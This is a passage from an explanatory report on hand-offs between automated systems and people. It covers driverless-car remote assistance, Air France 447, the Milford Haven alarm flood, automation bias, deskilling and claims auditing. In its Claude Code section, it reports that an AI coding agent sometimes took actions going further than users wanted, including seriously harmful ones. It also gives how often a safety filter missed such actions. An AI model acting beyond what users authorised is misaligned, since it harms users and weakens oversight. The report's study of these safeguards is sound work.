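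Companies describe their fallbacks in general terms. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey in Interiano's letter that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told him that its cars can keep driving to find a place to pull over if they lose contact. Motional's cars stop before asking remote staff for help, and the company may send someone in person if the staff cannot solve the problem.

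Tesla and Waymo also have ways to remotely move a car that has stopped in a bad place. Tesla's remote staff can take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training. These tools need a working connection, so they can't replace a safe fallback on the car itself.

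### Comparing the time available with the time needed

A hand-off can work only if the system stays safe long enough for a person to notice the alert, understand the situation, and act, and for that action to take effect.

In the earlier example of falling chlorine, the level reaches its lower acceptable limit 150 minutes after the plant detects the fall. Suppose the operator needs 45 minutes to drive in, 20 to find the fault and 15 to fix it, and the new dose takes 30 minutes to reach the outlet. That adds up to 110 minutes, so somebody has to answer the phone within 40 minutes of detection.

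Drivers have only seconds to take over from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies gave drivers an urgent reason to react. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) instead asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong. Those with nothing else to do took a median of 4.6 seconds and at most 26 seconds, while those who were reading took a median of 6.1 seconds and at most 21 seconds.

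The unhurried times probably overstate how long people would take in an emergency. The short times measure only when a driver takes the controls, which may be well before the driver is driving properly. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention. When such a car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand", which must escalate within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. A severe failure can justify starting the manoeuvre immediately.

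For an event that the car can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before it gets there, even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the top speed the regulation has allowed since 2023, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the stopping manoeuvre should normally use, takes another 163 metres, so the car must call the driver at least 524 metres before the event. This rule is well designed because it doesn't assume a fast response, and some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have taken longer than 10 seconds.

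A broader rule, UN Regulation 185, will cover automated driving generally. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), but it is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

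The new regulation relies less on fixed tests. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The time allowed for a hand-off can therefore differ between a slow car in a traffic jam and a fast one on an open road, but a regulator has to judge each argument.

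Canada, three European countries and the European Transport Safety Council have already proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. One would require the car to stop by itself instead of attempting a hand-off when there is too little time. Another would tighten the test of whether the driver is ready, so that a hand on the steering wheel would no longer be enough. The driver would have to be physically able to reach the controls, look at the parts of the scene that matter and respond appropriately to the transfer.

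Nuclear engineers allow much more time. The German safety standard KTA 3501 requires automatic systems to handle the first 30 minutes of an accident without needing manual action. Operators may act sooner, but the plant's safety case can't depend on it. Allowing this much time costs money because the automation has to handle more by itself, and a car at motorway speed can't give its driver 30 minutes. In both cases, though, the designer has to improve the fallback if the person can't reliably act in time.

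### What the message should contain

The person who answers needs to know what changed, what the automation has done, what it needs from them, by when, and what will happen if nobody responds. A message from the water works could read:

> Chlorine was 0.75 mg/L at 02:00 and is falling by 0.1 an hour. The usual range is 0.85 to 1.15. The dosing pump has reached full speed and the controller is holding it there. Please come to the plant and check the pump and its pipe. Accept this call by 02:15 or the system will phone the second operator. If nobody has accepted by 02:40, it will stop the pumps and supply the town from the tank.

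An alarm reading "CHLORINE LOW" would cover only the first point. The pump speed is especially useful because it shows that the controller can no longer compensate for the fault. The message also gives measurements before any explanation. If the system reported a blocked pipe when the fault was in the sensor, the operator could spend half an hour on the wrong repair.

The system should keep calling until someone accepts the job, because a tired person may press "acknowledge" just to silence the phone.

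When Motional's cars request help, they send the context and a proposed plan, which the remote worker can approve or replace. Approving a plan is faster than making one, but the worker also sees the scene through the car's interpretation, which may be wrong. Showing the raw camera view beside the plan is a partial remedy. The companies that wrote to Markey all say that the vehicle can reject unsafe advice, though Tesla describes this only as a set of limits on remote commands. If the car rejects a worker's advice, the worker needs to know that it did and why, or they may keep sending the same instruction.

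The system can also remove distractions. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the car to suspend its displays for other activities, such as watching films, when it issues a transition demand.

### Action plans and a ladder for unanswered calls

A control chart signal does not identify its cause, so staff need a written plan for what to check. Zwetsloot and colleagues call this an out-of-control action plan. It may require staff to stop the process and investigate, or only to watch it more closely. They point out that stopping is often impossible, increasingly in modern factories and nearly always in public health surveillance.

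For a high chlorine reading, the operator could begin by testing a sample with a separate instrument. If the sample reads 1.00 and the sensor 1.20, the operator replaces the sensor and leaves the dose unchanged. If both read 1.20, the operator checks the dosing valve, then the flow meter. The quickest check that separates the likely causes should come first. The plan also needs a final step for the common case in which nobody finds the cause, such as testing a sample every hour until morning. Without one, staff will either search all night or stop at an arbitrary point.

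The plan should specify who is called next if the first person doesn't answer, and after how long. The water works has 40 minutes, so it could allow 15 for the first operator, 15 for the second and 10 for the supervisor. After that, nobody could get there and restore the dose in time, so the controller should stop the pumps without waiting for the chlorine to reach 0.5 mg/L.

Chile tried to build such a ladder for a whole economy. In 1971 Salvador Allende's government, which was nationalising much of the country's industry, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to help run it. Under the resulting Project Cybersyn, factories sent production figures by telex to a computer in Santiago, where software compared each new figure with its recent history and looked for signs of a real change.

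Beer described the escalation procedure in *Brain of the Firm* (second edition, 1981). A warning went first to the factory concerned, whose managers had a set time to solve the problem. If the figure had not recovered by then, the warning passed to the next level, and so on towards the government. Beer called these signals "algedonic", from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

The time limit was meant to protect the factory's independence as well as to get problems solved. Managers could deal with problems themselves, and ministers would hear only about those that persisted. Critics feared that the same network could become a tool of central control. This is a fair worry, because whoever sets the time limits decides how much independence a factory has. A manager who expects blame when a warning is escalated also has a reason to inflate the factory's figures.

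We cannot tell from Cybersyn whether the ladder would have worked. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) reports that about 27% of the nationalised enterprises had joined to some degree by May 1973, and that the military coup that September ended the project. The telex network helped the government coordinate supplies during a national strike in October 1972, but this was ordinary communication between people and did not test the automatic warnings.

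An escalation ladder has weaknesses that Beer's design didn't remove. People higher up usually have more authority but know less about the machine, so the supervisor at the water works may be able to order a shutdown but not to clear a pipe. One event can also send many signals up at once. Waymo sends its most complex cases to a specialist team and moves work to another centre if one fails, which adds skill and capacity at the upper levels. The ladder still needs a last step that works when nobody answers.

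### Returning to automatic operation

The conditions for returning to automatic operation should be stricter than the conditions for leaving it. Suppose a fault has moved the average chlorine level to exactly 1.15 mg/L, the upper control limit. If the controller handed off to an operator above that limit and resumed below it, half the readings would fall on each side and the plant would change modes about 12 times a day.

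Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for handing off and for returning to automatic control. The water works could hand off at 1.15 but allow a return only after four successive readings between 0.90 and 1.10. If the average is still 1.15 and readings are independent, four such readings would occur by chance about once in 11 weeks. Once the process is back to normal, getting them takes 4.5 hours on average. A stricter rule would keep an operator at the plant longer for little benefit.

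Good readings don't prove that anyone has found the cause, as a sticking valve may free itself for an afternoon. After a minor signal, the controller could resume by itself once the readings meet the criteria for restarting. After a major alarm, a person should restart the plant, preferably the one who made the repair or someone who has read their notes. Similarly, Regulation 157 requires the driver to restart the engine after the car has carried out a stopping manoeuvre before the automated system can be switched on again. If the operator found no cause, the plant can resume with closer monitoring, for instance by giving a cusum the same head start used after a repair, so that it signals sooner.

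The transfer can leave people unsure who is in control. One proposed amendment to Regulation 185 would have the car reduce its steering and braking gradually as the driver takes over, and increase them again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely. This is safer than withdrawing them abruptly. But a driver who feels the car resist may not know whether the hand-off has failed, so another proposed amendment would require the car to notify the driver promptly that it has ended the transfer and why.

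### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigators, describes a hand-off that surprised the crew.

Ice crystals probably blocked the plane's airspeed probes at 35,000 feet, about eight minutes after the captain had left two co-pilots at the controls and gone to rest. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched to a mode with less protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

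The co-pilot who took over pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The original fault, incorrect airspeed readings, lasted only 29 seconds on the left-hand display and at most about a minute on the right-hand one.

The crew received many messages about the consequences of the fault, but none on the aircraft's warning screen clearly showed that the measured speeds disagreed. The pilots noticed the loss of reliable airspeed readings themselves, but neither called for the relevant procedure, which was based on setting a known pitch and thrust. They had no high-altitude training in that procedure or in flying by hand.

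The cues then became harder to interpret. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the computers treated the wing's angle readings as invalid, and the warning stopped although the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the right response, but when the pilot did so, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

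The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guides the pilot's steering, also disappeared and reappeared several times. At times it indicated a climb, and the BEA thought this may have encouraged the pilot to keep pulling up. It recommended reviewing whether the bars should return by themselves or only after the crew acts. In this case, they should have stayed off until someone decided to trust them again.

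The investigators attributed the accident partly to design, but also to the pilot's inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in a similar way and landed safely. Those flights show that a prepared crew could manage the hand-off, but when a system depends on the crew's reaction in the first minute, that reaction will sometimes be wrong. When the captain returned after about a minute and a half, the aircraft was already falling, and he could not find out from the instruments or his colleagues what had happened.

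### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. Providers can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it.

The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement matters most for the fallback, because a button that stopped a car in a motorway lane would hardly meet it.

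These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

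Neither invented example clearly falls under Article 14. The Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, so a learned model that controlled the chlorine could qualify. A controller that only follows rules written by engineers, however, probably isn't an AI system under the Act. For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, so a program that pays for car repairs would fall outside it.

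Article 14 sets no response time, staffing level or threshold for calling a person, and it does not require a person to approve every decision. But for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, it requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

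## How well people handle what is handed to them

Two people must separately confirm a biometric match because one person may get it wrong. Most hand-offs have no second check, so the outcome depends on how well one person responds.

### The school bus in Austin

According to the NTSB, a driverless Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The bus was facing the other way, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Three vehicles in the next lane drove past. The car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another vehicle passed before a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied no. The car then wrongly passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash.

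In this case the hand-off made the decision worse. If nobody had answered, the car would presumably have stayed where it was, which was the right place.

Investigators have not yet said why the worker got it wrong. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, written before the preliminary account came out, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The wording may have contributed, because it combines two questions. A worker would answer no either if they doubted that the vehicle was a school bus or if they thought its lights were off. The passing traffic may also have made the bus look inactive.

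In November 2026 the US road safety regulator began reviewing whether Waymo's software fix keeps its cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the incidents happened after the company said the fix was fully installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Better driving software may not prevent a case like the one in January, in which the car stopped but then drove on because of a person's answer.

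### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running software on a user's computer. In manual mode, the user must approve commands before it runs them. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic filter the default for several of its plans and published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which compares the filter with manual approval. Anthropic ran this study on its own product and had an interest in the result.

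Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the filter blocked 89% of the same ones. The published figures give this breakdown:

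| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People added very little to the filter. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, while the filter alone would have stopped 937. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the filter's, people would have blocked about 16, so the commands that the filter missed were evidently harder for people to catch too.

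Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the filter's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is much too large to be due to chance. But the study can't show how carefully people guard their own work. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to read each command. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The study also counted only dangerous commands, so a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

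An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports tests of the filter on less obvious dangers. The filter blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion as the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the filter. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and another AI model graded the harm.

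Users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. Most commands are harmless, so even careful readers would approve them, and someone who rejects a plan may simply want something different. Still, the contrast suggests that people think harder about a question that covers the whole job. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off.

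### The fallback to manual approval

When the filter blocks an action, Claude normally looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. If there is no screen to display the request, it ends the process.

This works much like a run rule on a control chart. If the filter blocked harmless actions independently at a rate of 0.4%, any given three in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times, and twenty blocks would take 5,000 actions on average. Reaching either limit therefore suggests that something about the session is unusual. (It need not be dangerous, since an agent that retries one harmless command in slightly different ways could also collect three blocks.)

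The fallback's weakness is that it sends the most doubtful sessions to human review, which caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the experiment. A user who knows that the filter has just blocked three actions may well read more carefully than a tester on the fiftieth prompt. Showing the three blocked actions together, with the reasons, would give that user a better chance of catching a dangerous command than returning to one prompt at a time.

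### What a low catch rate does to the claims office

The claims office set its threshold on the assumption that clerks are nearly always right. Of the 400 claims they review each day, the program would get 68 wrong. The reviews cost $3,200, and catching all 68 errors would save $10,880. The reviews therefore pay for themselves only if clerks catch at least 29% of the errors.

Clerks who caught 70% of the errors would let about 20 through, but the reviews would still be worthwhile. If they caught only 13.6%, they would find about nine errors, worth roughly $1,500, and the office would lose money on each day's reviews. Clerks who work through a claim from the beginning should do much better than people approving commands, but clerks who see the program's answer first and only confirm it might not.

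### Attention and rare targets

People become worse at watching for a signal after a fairly short time. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. The pointer made a double jump twelve times in each half-hour, and the volunteers had to press a key each time. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour.

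A jump was over in a moment, so anyone whose mind wandered would miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a scan, by contrast, stays on the screen until the person moves on. People still miss things in scans when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to search simulated baggage images. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

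People who seldom find anything may miss more because they give up each search sooner, or because they press "nothing there" out of habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reviews evidence for both explanations. Letting people correct their last answer can remove the extra misses in easy searches, but they persist in harder ones, so habit can't be the full explanation.

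People seem to miss the rarest targets most often. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may have missed some of the rarest items because they had hardly ever seen them and didn't know what to look for.

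A good case-level check reduces this problem by concentrating the errors in the cases people review. In the claims office's review queue, 17% of the program's decisions are wrong, compared with 5% across all claims. The clerk who audits a random sample of automatic payments has a harder job, because only about two in every 100 are wrong.

### Trust in automated advice

People who receive an answer from a machine tend to adopt it, even when they could have found the right one themselves, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced,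 the figures were 82% and 46%.

Experience helped somewhat, but even experts were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. Following advice that is usually right is reasonable, since a radiologist who ignored a good system would make more mistakes overall. But hand-offs are meant for the cases where the automation is least reliable, so including the program's preferred answer in the message can reduce the value of asking a person.

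### Loss of skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date.

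In examinations done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before it was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland had suspended its screening programme, so the centres had room to examine more patients for other reasons. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and a busier schedule could itself have lowered detection. The adjusted analysis accounted for patients' age and sex, but it could not account for every difference.

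Lack of practice is also an unlikely cause, because the doctors did almost half of the later examinations without the software. They may instead have got used to its help and looked less carefully when it was off.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested whether any such loss lasts. Their Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used it and in 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after adjusting for which doctor did each examination. Some of the doctors with low detection rates did few of the later examinations.

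Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary. Their result is only moderately reassuring, because its margin of error for experienced doctors allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cited as reassuring a separate study in which unaided detection did not decline over three years. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors may improve over that time anyway, which could hide a loss. Sánchez found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI only in the Polish study.

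### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge brought several of these problems together in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the automation, which people struggle to do well for long periods, and take over when it fails.

Operators usually take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than ordinary operation requires. But they have had less practice, because the machine has been doing the ordinary work. An operator who has just taken over a plant must also work out what state it is in, which someone who had been controlling it all morning would already know. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may require the most operator training, since its operators get the least practice on the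 job.

The argument applies closely to an unattended water works. Suppose the plant has two real faults a year and five operators who share the calls. Each operator then deals with a real fault about once every two and a half years. A simple chart also gives about 24 false alarms a year, so only one call in 13 is real. An operator who has driven in for nothing several times may be slow to believe the next call.

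It applies less closely to the claims office, where five reviewers each handle about 80 claims a day. They get plenty of practice, but only on odd claims, and may gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like.

Bainbridge's argument means that a designer can't assume an operator will be as capable after ten years of automation as on the day it began. It doesn't show that automation makes a plant less safe overall, because a controller that prevents fifty faults a year may still prevent most of the harm, even if it leaves operators worse at handling the two it doesn't prevent.

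### Alarm rates and the Milford Haven explosion

The operator in Bainbridge's account has little to do until something fails, and may then have far too much. On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Liquid built up in part of the plant because a control valve had stayed shut. The operators tried to open it, and the control system wrongly showed it as open. The excess liquid overloaded the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas, and a corroded pipe gave way. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid escaped, with 26 injuries and rebuilding costs of about £48 million.

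Two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the official report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator. HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, says the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. Their screens also lacked an overview of the process. A display comparing the liquid entering a vessel with the liquid leaving it could have shown that a valve was not really open.

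Besides the alarms, HSE blamed poor maintenance, a plant change whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With a fixed rule for shutting down, the operators would not have had to decide whether to do so during the worst of the upset.

EEMUA 191, from a British-based association of engineering companies, is one of two widely used guides that now give figures for how many alarms one operator can handle. In steady operation, it rates an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes as very likely acceptable and one every two minutes as probably too demanding. In the first ten minutes after a major upset, up to ten alarms should be manageable and more than 100 is definitely excessive; the rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 in ten minutes.

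ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, gives similar figures. About 150 alarms a day per operator is very likely acceptable, and about 300 is the most an operator can manage. The standard also defines an alarm as something that requires a timely response, so a message that needs no action should not be an alarm. IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary 24 Jul 94* likewise recommends documenting the necessary response to each alarm and limiting the number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor.

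These figures come mainly from industrial experience and are for staffed control rooms. Phoning an on-call operator every ten minutes through the night would meet the steady-state guideline, but no one could work that way for long. The figures are still a useful comparison for other kinds of hand-off. Someone who answers 50 permission prompts in two hours while doing other work gets one every 2.4 minutes, which is close to the rate that EEMUA considers too demanding.

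### Asking fewer and better questions

Asking fewer questions should help, since the testers in Anthropic's study blocked fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. But even early in a session they missed about 83% of dangerous commands, so the questions have to change too. A coding agent could present its whole plan for approval and ask again only before doing something outside that plan. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that users would read it, although they might not notice one dangerous step among twenty harmless ones.

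A larger question still has to be clear. Waymo could ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its lights are flashing or its stop arms are out, and let the worker answer "can't tell". The car should stay where it is unless the answers clearly permit it to move. This would take a few more seconds, but the children's safety matters much more than the delay.

### Planted test cases

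Many countries require airports to mix test cases into screeners' real work. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and tells a screener who spots it that it was a test. Airports mainly use the system to train screeners and monitor their performance, but it may also make them better at finding real threats.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched images for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real images contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra images with a T among 250 real ones and gave feedback on the extra images, students found more of the real Ts. They rarely reported a T that was not there.

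The benefit was narrow, in that students who had to look for either a T or an O improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted images. Eye tracking showed that the planted images drew attention towards similar-looking items but did not make people inspect more of the display. At the claims office, planting only forged invoices might therefore help clerks find forgeries but do little to help them notice a garage that bills for parts it never fitted.

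Chen and Howe had less success with a method meant for breast screening. They replaced two readers with one who also saw about five images with planted targets for every seven real images, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, the readers were volunteers instead of radiologists, and the tumours were simulated. Readers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell tumours from harmless spots did not convincingly improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

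Wolfe's group had met the same problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven methods they tried for improving the detection of rare targets, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. Whether the bursts are worth using depends on the consequences of a false alarm. At the claims office a clerk loses a few minutes, whereas in breast screening a healthy woman has to come back for more tests.

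Planted cases measure people's performance, so they are useful even if they don't improve it. If the claims office plants 50 known errors and a clerk catches 35, the clerk's true catch rate is probably between 56% and 81%. That is well above the 29% at which reviews pay for themselves, at least for errors like the planted ones.

### Practice and second opinions

Practice is the obvious answer to the problem Bainbridge raised, but it has to cover the right skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The Air France 447 accident also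 began with false airspeed readings. An operator at the water works should therefore practise finding a faulty sensor as well as adjusting the dose by hand.

The Polish results suggest that occasionally working without the automation may not be enough to maintain skill, since those doctors often worked unaided and still found fewer adenomas. Practice with feedback, such as a second examination of recorded cases, might work better because it would show doctors what they had missed.

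A second reader helps less than independent mistakes would imply, because people tend to miss the same things. If two readers each missed 30% of errors independently, they would both miss only 9%. Chen and Howe cite an experiment by Wolfe's group in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Becker and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive. In one study a second searcher reduced the effect of rarity, and in another it did not.

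The second person should at least answer before seeing the first person's answer or the software's. The radiologists in the MASAI trial could see the AI score, so their readings were not independent of it. Reserving second opinions for answers that could do serious harm would also save money. For example, Waymo could require two workers to agree before a car that has stopped for a school bus moves on, but still let one worker deal with a blocked driveway.

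### Whether a filter should replace the person

An automatic filter can reduce the number of questions that reach a person. Anthropic's filter has two stages. The first is quick and cautious, and in the company's tests it flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions that went too far. The second stage examines only flagged actions and releases most of them. It reduces needless blocks to 0.4%, but raises the miss rate to 17%.

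A more cautious design would skip the second stage and send a person everything the first stage flags. In 10,000 ordinary actions, that would mean about 850 needless questions instead of 40 needless blocks. The person would then be looking for a few dangerous commands among hundreds of harmless ones, a task people do badly.

This is a good argument for letting the filter decide alone. Its catch rate in Anthropic's study was more than six times as high as the testers' and did not fall during long sessions. Keeping a human reviewer as well would have stopped only six more commands out of 1,053, and would have meant constant interruptions. A nominal human check can even do harm if it makes a company feel safe enough to give the agent wider powers.

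The filter's errors support the other side of the argument. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up some proposed changes may not want it to overwrite the project's history. The filter has to guess at intentions that the user already knows. One filter also serves a very large number of users, so a single flaw can affect them all at once, whereas careless people make different mistakes.

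The average tester also does not represent a specialist who reviews a few important changes well. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and still recommends that users review such changes themselves.

For frequent actions that are easy to undo, the evidence favours the filter, because a tired person adds little and mistakes do little harm. For rare actions with severe consequences, such as deleting a company's customer database, the filter should run first and a person should still have to approve the action. That person might then see three requests a week instead of a hundred a day, and have time to check each one. Occasionally planting a request that should be refused would test whether they are checking.

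## Checking and revising the range in use

Planted cases test the people who review hand-offs. Nobody reviews the cases that the procedure decides alone, so mistakes among them can go unnoticed. At the claims office, the program makes about 32 mistakes a day among the claims it pays. If that number doubled to 64, the clerks' queue might look the same.

Complaints fill only part of this gap, because customers often complain when they receive too little but seldom when they receive too much. An office that corrected its program only after complaints would gradually cause it to overpay.

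### Auditing accepted cases at random

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of accepted cases, as the claims office does with 100 automatic payments a day. The clerk should decide each claim before seeing what the program paid, to avoid automation bias.

An audit that finds no errors shows only that the error rate is probably below a limit, which depends on how many cases were checked. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n random cases is (1 − p)^n. For an error rate of 0.1% and 3,000 cases, that is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so an auditor needs about 3,000 cases without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. At that confidence level, the highest plausible rate after an audit with no errors is about 3/n, so a day of 100 claims without an error rules out only rates above about 3%.

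At 100 audits a day, 3,000 cases take 30 working days, and the result applies only if the program and its claims stay much the same throughout. Even a program with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 audits without an error. After one error, the auditor needs about 4,750 cases in total to reach the same conclusion. An auditor who catches only 70% of errors needs about 4,300 cases even if they find none.

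The office can audit large claims at a higher rate than small ones, provided it corrects for the difference when it estimates the overall error rate. Suppose that in ten days the program pays 1,000 large claims and 15,000 small ones, and clerks recheck a random 500 of each. They find 40 errors among the large claims (8%) and 8 among the small ones (1.6%). The error rate in the combined sample is 4.8%, but large claims are overrepresented in it. Applying each group's rate to all its claims gives 80 + 240 = 320 errors in 16,000 payments, or 2%. If clerks instead audit whichever claims look odd, they may find more errors, but they can't estimate how many remain.

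### Charting the program's own behaviour

The audit is slow, so the office should also chart figures that arrive sooner.

| What the office charts | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as the share of claims with a photograph | Immediately | A change in the right answer, for example after a new tax rule |
| Outputs, such as the average payment | Immediately | Overpayments and underpayments that cancel out |
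| Referral rate, normally 20% | The same day | Mistakes the program makes with high confidence |
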